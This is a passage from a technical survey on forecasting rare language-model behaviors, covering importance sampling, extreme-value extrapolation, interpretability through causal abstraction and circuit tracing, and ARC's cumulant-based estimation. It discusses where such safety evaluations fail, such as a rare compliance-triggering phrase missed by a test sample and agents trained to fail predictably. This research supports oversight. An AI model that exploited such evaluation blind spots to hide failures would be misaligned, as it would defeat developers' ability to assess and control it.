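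The same idea works when the model's output is random. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the target model partway through its replies and focus the remaining sampling on the partial replies that seem most likely to end in the rare event. In methods of this kind, if a partial reply is copied ten times, each copy gets a tenth of its weight, which keeps the total probability correct. The approach needs no separate proposal model, but it does need a way to tell which partial replies are promising, and it could easily miss a failure that begins like an ordinary reply.

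### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Importance sampling and nested sampling both have to produce the behavior at some point. Extreme-value theory offers a way to predict failures larger than any in the test. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, adapted the theory to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

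They start from r(x), the probability that a given query x leads to the behavior. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no harmful reply at all, but the values of r(x) still differ, and the highest ones contain information about what a larger set of queries would include. Write r(n) for the level that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the worst value to expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

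−ln r(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. The formula follows if the largest values of −ln(−ln r(x)) behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the maximum of many independent draws tends to take.

The exponent of r(n) therefore shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries has a 10^-8 probability of getting a harmful reply and the worst of 1,000 has a 10^-6 probability, the exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is then 10^-4.5 for 10,000 queries and 10^-3.375, or about one in 2,400, for 100,000. A tester who had seen only refusals would have reason to expect that repeating the worst of 100,000 queries a few thousand times would produce a harmful reply.

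Small errors in the test change the forecast a lot. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had been about three times higher, at 10^-5.5, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been six times higher.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than tenfold must often have missed by far more. Only 34% of the forecasts were underestimates, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

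Both the choice of queries and the model's replies are random. The tester needs r(x) for each query, and measuring it by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In most of the experiments, the team instead used the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, which takes a single forward pass if the tester can read token probabilities. This measure misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the method predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts, and was correct 75% of the time.

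Importance sampling could supply better values of r(x), and Angell and colleagues tried this with their paraphrased requests. They used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so the 30% included other wordings of nearly every request in the 70%. Predicting the worst case among entirely new requests would be a harder test.

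An extrapolation goes wrong when the tail of the distribution changes shape beyond the data. If one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing all such queries. The ten highest values used for the fit would then come from ordinary queries and would not reveal the phrase's effect. The forecast for the highest success rate among 100,000 queries might still be one in 2,400, even though there is an 86% chance that at least one of them succeeds on every attempt.

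Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for sets of queries up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but real deployments can be much larger. They also drew both sets from the same distribution, although people who want harmful information will change their queries when the first ones fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents so that the tail of their risk scores follows the forecast. A good forecast for such an agent is not evidence that the method works on agents without this training.

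### A benchmark with known answers

To test estimation methods, researchers need rare events whose true rates they know. Wu and Hilton built the first such benchmark for language models in 2024, using models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, such as random strings of Spanish words or of tokens from Python code, and ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to measure how often it ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next. They picked tokens with rates between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and allowed each method as much computation as 65,536 model runs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned an estimate of zero.

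The models ran at temperature 0, so only the input was random. Wu and Hilton tried two versions of importance sampling, reweighting prompts instead of replies. Both used the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output, to find prompts that favored the target token. One version changed the probability of each input token separately and did better on the smaller models. The other, which did better on the larger models, moved from one complete prompt to another and could account for combinations of tokens.

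They compared these with activation extrapolation, which does not require finding a prompt that produces the event. The better of two versions records the activations just before the model's final step on a sample of ordinary prompts. It splits each set of activations into two parts, pairs every first part with every second part, and counts how many combinations would produce the target token. 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion combinations. If the event requires two conditions that each hold for one prompt in 10,000, the method can estimate its probability as one in 100 million even if no sampled prompt meets both conditions. This estimate assumes that the two parts are independent, so it is wrong if the conditions tend to occur together or to exclude each other.

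Importance sampling scored best and activation extrapolation second, both ahead of plain sampling. But the importance-sampling methods often found no suitable prompt and returned zero, and the scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates before scoring them. A developer who doesn't know the true rates couldn't make this adjustment.

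Parulekar and Liu returned to the benchmark in July 2026 with a scoring rule that can handle estimates of zero. They added a nested method that works on activations, with a score that measures how far the target token is from being the model's top choice. The importance-sampling methods again often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the nested method performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model.

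Penalizing underestimates more heavily changed the ranking of the methods. Under the 2024 rule, the penalty is R − ln R − 1, where R is the true rate divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets only 1.4. Activation extrapolation then beat the nested method because it tended to overestimate. Overestimating may be the better kind of error for someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, although relying on a method that always overestimates will also mean holding back safe models.

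The nested method moves through activations according to a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, and that distribution may be wrong in the region where the rare event lies. Parulekar and Liu traced some of the method's worst underestimates to this problem. The true rates are also inexact, because at a rate of 10^-9, even 4.3 billion runs yield only about four events.

These results cover only tiny models and single tokens, so they don't settle which method would work best on a large model that writes long replies. Wu and Hilton also describe a model on which importance sampling must fail. It computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, so the search would find nothing and the estimate would be zero. But someone who knows what the function does can treat its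 output as 256 coin tosses and estimate the probability of a chosen output as 2^-256 without running the model. The Alignment Research Center has since extended this kind of reasoning with cumulant propagation, which estimates rates for networks with random weights without using samples.

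## Simplified accounts of a network's internal workings

Someone who knows that a network computes SHA-256 can estimate a rate that no practical amount of sampling would reveal. For most networks, nobody has such a description, so researchers try to extract one from the activations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

An interpretability abstraction consists of a map, which converts activations into the values of a few higher-level variables, and an algorithm, which specifies how those variables depend on the input and how the output depends on them. For the alarm network, the map could subtract the second neuron's value from the first's to recover the difference d = x1 − x2. On the input (0.7, 0.2), the neurons hold 0.5 and 0, so the map gives d = 0.5. The algorithm is then to compute d and take its absolute value.

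Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the weights already provide a complete causal explanation of a network, but not one that people can understand. It is often easy to invent a simple algorithm for the same task, but hard to show that the network works that way. They use causal abstraction as the criterion for whether it does.

### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network takes three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. It might add x and y first, or y and z, or all three at once. These algorithms give the same answers, so checking the network's outputs can't show which one it uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain a test that can distinguish between them. The hypothesis being tested is that the network computes x + y, stores the result in a group of neurons, L, and then adds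 z.

To test this hypothesis, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations at L. They then run it on (1, 2, 3), replacing the activations at L with the recorded ones. If the hypothesis is right, L now holds 9 instead of 3, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the rest of the network ignores L, the output will still be 6. If L holds the sum of all three digits, the output will be 15. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

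An output of 12 is consistent with the network storing x + y at L, but a network that stored y + z or x + z there would also output 12, because each digit of (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than the corresponding digit of (1, 2, 3). To distinguish the three possibilities, the researcher can record the activations on (4, 6, 9) and copy those into the run on (1, 2, 3). The output should then be 13 if L stores x + y, 16 if it stores y + z, and 15 if it stores x + z.

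The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if all such tests succeed. In general, the condition is

simplify(network run on x with a change) = algorithm run on x with the matching change.

On the left, the researcher intervenes in the network and then translates the result into the higher-level variables. On the right, they simplify the network first and then intervene in the algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) requires the two results to match for every input and every intervention that the account covers. With no intervention, the condition only requires the algorithm to give the same output as the network, a requirement that all three ways of adding would satisfy.

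Probing takes less work. A researcher trains a small classifier to read a variable, such as x + y, from the activations. But the activations may contain this information even if it doesn't affect the output. Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which a probe finds information that the network never uses.

### Scoring the match

Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is right on all four of its possible inputs but scores 81.25%. The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and the proposed algorithm has two variables to swap, which makes 32 tests. The network and the algorithm agree on 26 of them.

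A variable seldom corresponds to a single neuron, so a common method, distributed alignment search, looks for directions in activation space (weighted combinations of many neurons). It trains these directions so that the results of swaps along them match the hypothesis as often as possible. Because the directions are tuned to fit the hypothesis, a fair score requires pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

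Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the method to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that they had trained to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, without errors. The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and held only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, no partial sum fitted every input, but x + y fitted better than the others, probably because the model processes text from left to right and can use x but not z when it processes y.

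One account did score 100% at every layer, but its only variable was the total, x + y + z, so it reveals almost nothing about how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues tried to do better by assigning different algorithms to different inputs and leaving some inputs unexplained. They found that explaining more inputs made the account less accurate. A high score therefore means little unless we also know how detailed the account is and how many inputs it explains.

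All of these accounts also predict the same outputs for numbers from 1 to 10, which anyone could have predicted from the test results. An account of the internals is useful for prediction only if it also holds for untested inputs, such as larger numbers, and swaps between inputs from 1 to 10 can't establish that it does.

### Replacement models and error terms

Nobody can write down and check an algorithm for everything a language model does. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, instead builds an account of a model's workings from features, which are patterns of activation that often correspond to something a person can name, such as being inside an acronym. Single neurons are less suitable because many respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

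A language model alternates attention layers with blocks of ordinary neurons, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The team trained a separate network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the output of those blocks using features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Only around a hundred of up to 30 million features are active at each token. Substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model, which people can study in place of the original.

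For an 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, because the test excluded easy tokens. But mismatches add up over a long reply. If a reply contained ten tokens this hard, and the matches were independent, the two models would write the same reply about one time in a thousand.

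To study one prompt, the team corrects the replacement with error terms. If an MLP block outputs 2.0 and the transcoder gives 1.7, the error term is 0.3, and adding it restores the correct value. They also fix the attention at the values it had when the original model processed the prompt. By design, the corrected replacement then reproduces the original's output exactly. This match doesn't help predict the model's response to a new prompt, because finding the new error terms requires running the original on that prompt.

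The corrected replacement provides an attribution graph, a diagram of how the tokens, features and error terms contribute to the output. In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to a feature for writing "DAG". A full graph can have millions of connections. The team's software typically removes 90% of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the explained behavior.

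The graphs have two gaps. Nothing leads into an error term, because nobody knows what produces the error. And since the attention is fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. The word "National" has little visible influence in the example, and the team suspects that it mainly affects attention.

A corrected replacement could also match the original's output while working differently inside. To check for this, the team changed the strength of features in the original model and found that the effects generally matched the graph, with some deviations. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organizations have since replicated and extended the method, according to the interpretability website Neuronpedia.

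Later work at Anthropic tried to reduce the errors. Transcoders describe addition as a lookup table, with separate features for facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) notes that models seem to arrange numbers geometrically and add them with a few simple operations, so the table leaves out the structure the models use to add. This omission could affect predictions, because the table gives no reason to expect a correct answer to a sum it doesn't contain.

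Researchers replaced transcoders' features with small linear transformations, each active on only some inputs. On one layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, their smallest version had a lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In an 18-layer model, the new components also responded to tiny input changes more like the original layer did, while transcoders got worse at this as they grew. The results are preliminary and compare single layers, so they don't show how often a complete replacement would choose the right token. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behavior.

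### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

A simplified account of the alarm network can match every observation and still be wrong on other inputs. Suppose a researcher studies the network only on inputs where x1 is larger than x2. The second neuron always outputs zero on these inputs, so the researcher leaves it out and describes the network as y = max(0, x1 − x2). This matches their data exactly. But on (0.02, 0.97), the real network outputs 0.95 and sounds the alarm, while the simplified version outputs 0. For inputs spread evenly over the unit square, the simplified version would give an alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 1%.

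In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the numbers that determine attention, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which those numbers varied most, and compared the simplified networks with the originals.

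A simplified network with as few as four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Anyone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

Another simplification, which made each position attend only to the token with the highest score, caused the opposite mistake. It matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on strings nested more than ten deep. A simplification can therefore match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

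This is partly because the researchers chose the directions using familiar data. A coarse feature, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, may be enough to predict the network's behavior on familiar strings, while its behavior on new strings depends on finer differences that the simplification discards. Choosing the directions with more varied data might help, but a feature that varies very little can still be essential on unusual inputs.

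Friedman and colleagues saw a similar gap in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained these networks on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when a network had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying a single attention head, one of the units that carry out attention, reduced agreement with the original network on such names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. But they found no clear gap on Java code that was more deeply nested than the training code. These networks were all small, and the experiments simplified one part at a time.

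### Equal test scores and different rules

A simplified account may fail on new inputs because the researcher left out something important, or because several rules fit the behavior on familiar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, deliberately created the second situation. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Half of the training strings had properly nested brackets, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore judge every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting.

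All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same two kinds. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but don't nest correctly. Sixty-six networks accepted all of these strings, as the counting rule requires. The nesting rule requires rejecting all of them, which only three networks did, though 28 rejected at least 90%.

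Eighteen networks judged the new strings by the first bracket alone. This rule would have given many wrong answers on familiar strings, so the networks can't have relied on it there. The team suspects that the rule is left over from early in training and that the finished networks suppress it only on familiar inputs. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training examples sometimes changed accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

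The team could not tell from test scores which rule a network would follow, so they looked at attention patterns on familiar strings. A string is badly nested if, at any point, more brackets have closed than opened. In some networks, an attention head separated the positions where this had happened from the rest. The team counted a head as tracking the nesting if it separated the two kinds of position on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

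Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to follow the nesting rule, meaning they rejected more than half of the new strings. Of the networks that followed the rule, 68% had such a head. Its presence was therefore strong evidence that a network would follow the rule, while its absence was much weaker evidence against this.

The result looks less impressive when compared with predictions from simpler information. The researchers tested how well different kinds of information ranked networks that they had kept out of the analysis. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network ranks above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rankings based on the attention heads scored 0.85, while rankings based only on the training settings, such as the number of layers, scored 0.95. The heads were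 more useful than the settings when the test networks had a combination of settings that was missing from the analysis. In that test, the heads scored 0.73 and the settings 0.54.

Li and colleagues next tested whether the networks used these heads to apply the rule. They made every head spread its attention evenly, which erases any pattern, and measured the networks' accuracy on the new strings. Accuracy fell in networks with one type of nesting head, as expected if the pattern helps to apply the rule, but rose in networks with another type. Heads of the second type were a sign that a network followed the nesting rule, even though their attention patterns reduced its accuracy.

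This second result depends on how the team classified the heads. It appeared when they used the heads' attention on the new strings. When they used attention on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, erasing the patterns tended to lower accuracy for both types. About a quarter of the heads of the second type changed their pattern between familiar and new strings. The experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and still work against it, which the paper calls "a proof of existence", not a general result.

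A second experiment gave a weaker result. It used 79 networks trained to turn English statements into questions, again with examples that fitted two rules. Of the networks with a certain attention head, 76% followed the grammatically correct rule on new sentences. The paper's figures imply that the share among all the networks was about two-thirds, only about nine percentage points lower. Erasing the head's pattern had almost no effect.

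Erasing attention patterns in the bracket networks reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. The sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The lack of an effect on familiar inputs is therefore poor evidence that a component will not matter on others.

### Predicting right and wrong answers

In a larger model, causal information did help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, would answer correctly on five tasks. In one task, the model had to judge whether an item's price fell between two given limits. The algorithm for that task has two intermediate variables: whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper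 one.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, begins by finding the activations that hold such a variable. The researchers copy those activations from each new question into the model's processing of several older questions that it answered correctly. If the model is still using the algorithm, the copied value should change the older answers as the algorithm predicts. The more consistently this happens, the more likely the model's answer to the new question is right.

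The team compared this with the model's confidence in its own answer and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. The table shows the scores on the price task for familiar questions and for questions in which another currency symbol replaces the dollar signs. As before, guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Familiar questions | Different currency |
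|---|---|---|
| Confidence (best version) | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe did better than the other methods on familiar questions but lost most of its advantage over guessing on unfamiliar ones, although the model's own accuracy fell only from 96% to 91%. Someone who chose a method by its results on familiar questions would have chosen the wrong one for unfamiliar questions.

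Counterfactual simulation scored best on eight of ten changes of this kind, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. It did less well where researchers knew less about the algorithm. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, it scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for confidence. Questions about law and algebra have little in common except the multiple-choice format, so the account covers only a small part of what the model does.

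Each prediction is about a single answer, and the researchers have to run the model on the question before they can make it. The method is therefore better suited to flagging doubtful answers as they come in than to forecasting, before release, how often a model will behave a certain way. The task also stayed the same when the questions were changed, so these results don't show whether the method would work on a new task or on a behavior such as deleting a user's files.

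Huang and colleagues also compared each variable's score on interchange tests with how well it predicted whether the model's answer was correct. Variables with higher interchange scores generally predicted better, but not when the scores were already close to 100%. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

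### Causal faithfulness or predictive success

Researchers disagree about which of these tests an account has to pass. Geiger and colleagues require causal faithfulness, and warn that without it interpretability risks producing "just-so" stories with no connection to the network's workings. They argue that neural networks are unusually well suited to causal experiments. Anyone with the weights can read and change every number in a network exactly, which nobody can do with the variables in an economy or the weather, so researchers have little excuse for leaving a claim untested.

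Li and colleagues hold that an account of a network succeeds if it predicts what the network will do on new inputs. This is a form of instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe what is really there. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers learn from correlations between traits such as red hair and sensitivity to pain. They add that precise interventions can mislead in a complex system, because changing one part may disturb others.

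Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, agree that a theory has to predict, but argue that prediction is not enough. Someone could predict well by fitting a curve to past results without understanding anything. These researchers want an explanation of how training produces a behavior. Such an explanation might let developers prevent the behavior, which a good forecast alone does not let them do.

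If the aim is only to forecast behavior, Li and colleagues have the stronger argument in principle. A forecast only has to be accurate, and their experiment shows that a pattern can help predict behavior without helping to produce it. But they had to train 270 networks and check what each did on the new strings to learn that the pattern was predictive. The developer of a large model usually has one network and a few predecessors, far too few to establish such a correlation. Causal tests work on a single network, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments the causal variables kept more of their predictive value when the inputs changed.

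Passing causal tests on familiar inputs isn't enough either. Interventions can also put a network into states that no input would produce. In the alarm network, copying only the second neuron's value from a run on (0.1, 0.9) into a run on (0.7, 0.2) makes the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.8, and the output is 1.3. No pair of inputs between 0 and 1 gives an output above 1. A researcher who correctly predicted 1.3 would show an understanding of how the neurons combine, but wouldn't have predicted anything that users will see.

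In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask for both kinds of evidence. They say an account should make claims that an experiment could refute, give the same result when others repeat the analysis, and predict behavior outside the data used to find it. They rate four common families of methods and find that none fully meets all three standards. They rate attention patterns as failing all three, which seems too harsh on prediction, since attention predicted the rule fairly well in Li and colleagues' small networks.

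### Several accounts of one network

When an account passes every test so far, other accounts may pass them too. At least two accounts fit the alarm network. In the first, the hidden layer holds the signed difference between the inputs, and the last step removes the sign. In the second, the hidden layer already holds the distance, and the last step copies it. If a researcher copies both hidden neurons' values from a run on (0.1, 0.9) into a run on (0.7, 0.2), both accounts predict an output of 0.8, which is what the network gives. Both accounts also predict the correct output for every other pair of inputs, but the hidden layer's variable records which input is larger only in the first account.

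Researchers can easily find competing accounts of the same network. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, because anyone can add useless steps to one that works. Causal tests rule out many of these, but not always all. Different subsets of a network's parts may reproduce the same behavior, and a single subset may have several possible interpretations. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers can find several features that appear to influence one behavior, but have no principled way to tell which, if any, is the true cause.

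The tools that find features add to the problem. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features much as transcoders do, can find different features in the same model when only their random starting weights differ. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* confirmed that cross-layer transcoders find interesting structure in language models, but its results hint that different tools may divide the same mechanism into different parts.

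Any explanation that lets people predict and control a network may be good enough if that is all they want, but if understanding requires a single correct account, researchers need stricter criteria to rule out the others. Pîslar and colleagues' method raises another possibility: a network may use different algorithms for different inputs, so that two partial accounts can both be right.

Rival accounts are a problem for prediction only when they predict different outputs. The two accounts of the alarm network give the same output for every possible input, so a forecaster can use either. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, give the example of a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose masculine words in Spanish. In its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit equally well. These accounts predict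 different outputs for a female doctor, and further analysis on the original data can't show which is right. Someone has to test the model on a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, or a man who isn't one.

To calculate a behavior rate, even with the right account, the forecaster also needs to know how often each value of the account's variables occurs. For the alarm, this meant finding the area of two triangles. The Alignment Research Center tries to calculate rates from the weights without requiring an account that a person could read.

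## Estimating behavior from the weights without running the network

One way to estimate a rate from the weights is to assume that the quantities inside a network are independent, then correct the estimate wherever the weights make them related. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether this assumption, the presumption of independence, could support a general method of estimation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been trying to build such a method.

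### Two clauses with the same inputs

We can first test an estimate on the network built from a two-clause formula, because the network's true rate is known to be 6/8, or 0.75. Each clause fails on exactly one of the eight inputs, so each holds with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, both would hold with probability 7/8 × 7/8 = 49/64, or about 0.766.

The estimate is slightly too high because both clauses depend on the same three variables. To correct it, write the rate in terms of failures:

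Pr(both hold) = 1 − Pr(first fails) − Pr(second fails) + Pr(both fail).

The presumption of independence estimates the last term, the probability that both clauses fail, as 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. But we can see from the formula, without trying any inputs, that the clauses can't both fail, because the first fails only when all three variables are false and the second only when all three are true. The last term is therefore zero, and the estimate becomes 1 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 3/4, which is exact.

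For a random formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses, the same presumption gives a rate of (7/8)^1200, or about 3 × 10^-70. This is the exact average over all random formulas of that size, but a particular formula can be far from it, depending on which clauses share variables. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for problems of this kind that compete with sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sketches the idea for a related problem. The estimator multiplies the conditions together one at a time and, after each step, replaces the result with the closest simple polynomial, which keeps the strongest connections and drops the rest.

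Whether conditions are independent matters most when a behavior is rare. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe rate is 10^-18. A tester could calculate this by estimating each condition's probability separately, which would take about 3 million runs in total, whereas seeing a single catastrophe would take around 10^18 runs. But if one underlying cause produces all three conditions, the rate could be as high as 10^-6, a trillion times the estimate. An estimator that presumes independence therefore needs a reliable way to detect when the conditions are not independent.

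### Following a distribution through the layers

Cumulant propagation, an estimator that Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in the same 2022 paper, works forward from the input through a network with many layers. It calculates an approximate description of the values that all the inputs produce, instead of following a single input as a forward pass does.

The description consists of statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means. The second-order cumulants are the variances, which measure how much each quantity varies, and the covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order describe relationships among larger groups of quantities, as well as features such as lopsidedness. These higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

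The alarm network is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose its inputs are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Before the ReLU, the first neuron's value is x1 − x2, which has mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The second neuron's value is the negative of this, so it has the same mean and variance, and the covariance of the two is −2. These figures are exact because weighted sums change cumulants according to simple rules.

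Standard formulas are enough for the ReLU step here, though it usually requires approximation. After the ReLU, each neuron has a mean of 0.564 and a variance of 0.682. The output y is the sum of the two neurons, so its mean is 1.128. One neuron is always zero when the other is positive, which gives them a covariance of −0.318. This reduces the variance of y to 0.727, from the 2 × 0.682, or about 1.36, it would be if the neurons were independent.

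The alarm sounds when y exceeds 0.9. An estimator that uses only the mean and variance of y would treat y as Gaussian and put the alarm rate at 61%. The true rate for these inputs is 52%. The estimate is too high mainly because y is lopsided. It can't fall below zero but has a long tail of high values. The third cumulant measures this lopsidedness, and a standard correction based on it lowers the estimate to 55%.

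Higher orders soon require a lot of computation. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many are duplicates. The estimator therefore tracks cumulants up to some order K and ignores the rest.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, worked out when this is accurate enough. They studied networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. In a wide network of this kind, each neuron sums many small, mostly unrelated contributions, so its distribution is close to Gaussian and low-order cumulants describe it well.

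When Wu and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method, its error stopped falling as the network got wider. The estimator replaces the ReLU with a sum of polynomials and drops the later terms. This does little harm for two different neurons, because their covariance is typically around 1/√n in a network of width n, and the dropped terms contain high powers of it. But a neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't shrink with width. The full method therefore separately calculates terms that involve the same neuron more than once, and for odd K it also tracks one number that summarizes part of the next order. Its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K.

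### Random networks, wide and deep

To estimate an average output with a typical error of ε, a tester needs about 1/ε² random runs. In a network of width n, each run takes around n² operations per layer, which makes n²/ε² in total. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs only about n/ε² operations, making it faster by a factor of n. The method would be no faster than sampling if it didn't store the cumulants in a compact form.

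The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows and that the activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, though the team expects the proof to extend to other functions. The speedup applies only when ε² is at most about 1/n², an accuracy that sampling would need around n² runs to reach. The method uses the weights of one particular network, but the guarantee covers only the average error over many random networks, so the method could do badly on some of them.

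The team tested the method at an ordinary width, on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. They used averages from about 17 billion runs of each network as the true values. Measured in arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and between 10 and 100 times as efficient with four. In some four-layer cases, they matched sampling's accuracy with less than 1/100 of the arithmetic. The Alignment Research Center notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

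To test estimates of rare events, the team changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it reported only whether a value exceeded 3. The cumulant method used about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing a probability of zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,700. For events 100 times rarer than that, around 2 in a million, the cumulant method's relative error was under 30%. It beat the other methods the team tried until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,700.

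The method works less well on deeper networks. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026) that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and it offered prizes for better ones. Contestants could use any method, including sampling.

The first prize round used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, reports in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best entries were mostly variations of sampling. For the second round, which closed in October 2026, the organizers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give cumulant methods a better chance.

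*A technique census of Phase 1* (August 2026), a contestant's summary of the published entries, reports that ARC's third-order method was 46 times as efficient as sampling at four layers, but only 1.3 times at 32. One entrant traced the decline to errors in the estimated means. Each layer passes these errors on at about full size, so they accumulate over the 32 layers. Using fourth-order cumulants at this depth made the program run out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

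Some contestants used the calculation to improve sampling rather than replace it. They ran random inputs through the network, compared the average activations in a middle layer with the calculated ones, and adjusted the average output to compensate for any difference. In one entry this more than halved the error measure. The summary doesn't describe how the most accurate entries worked, because the teams behind them published nothing.

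### Why training makes it harder

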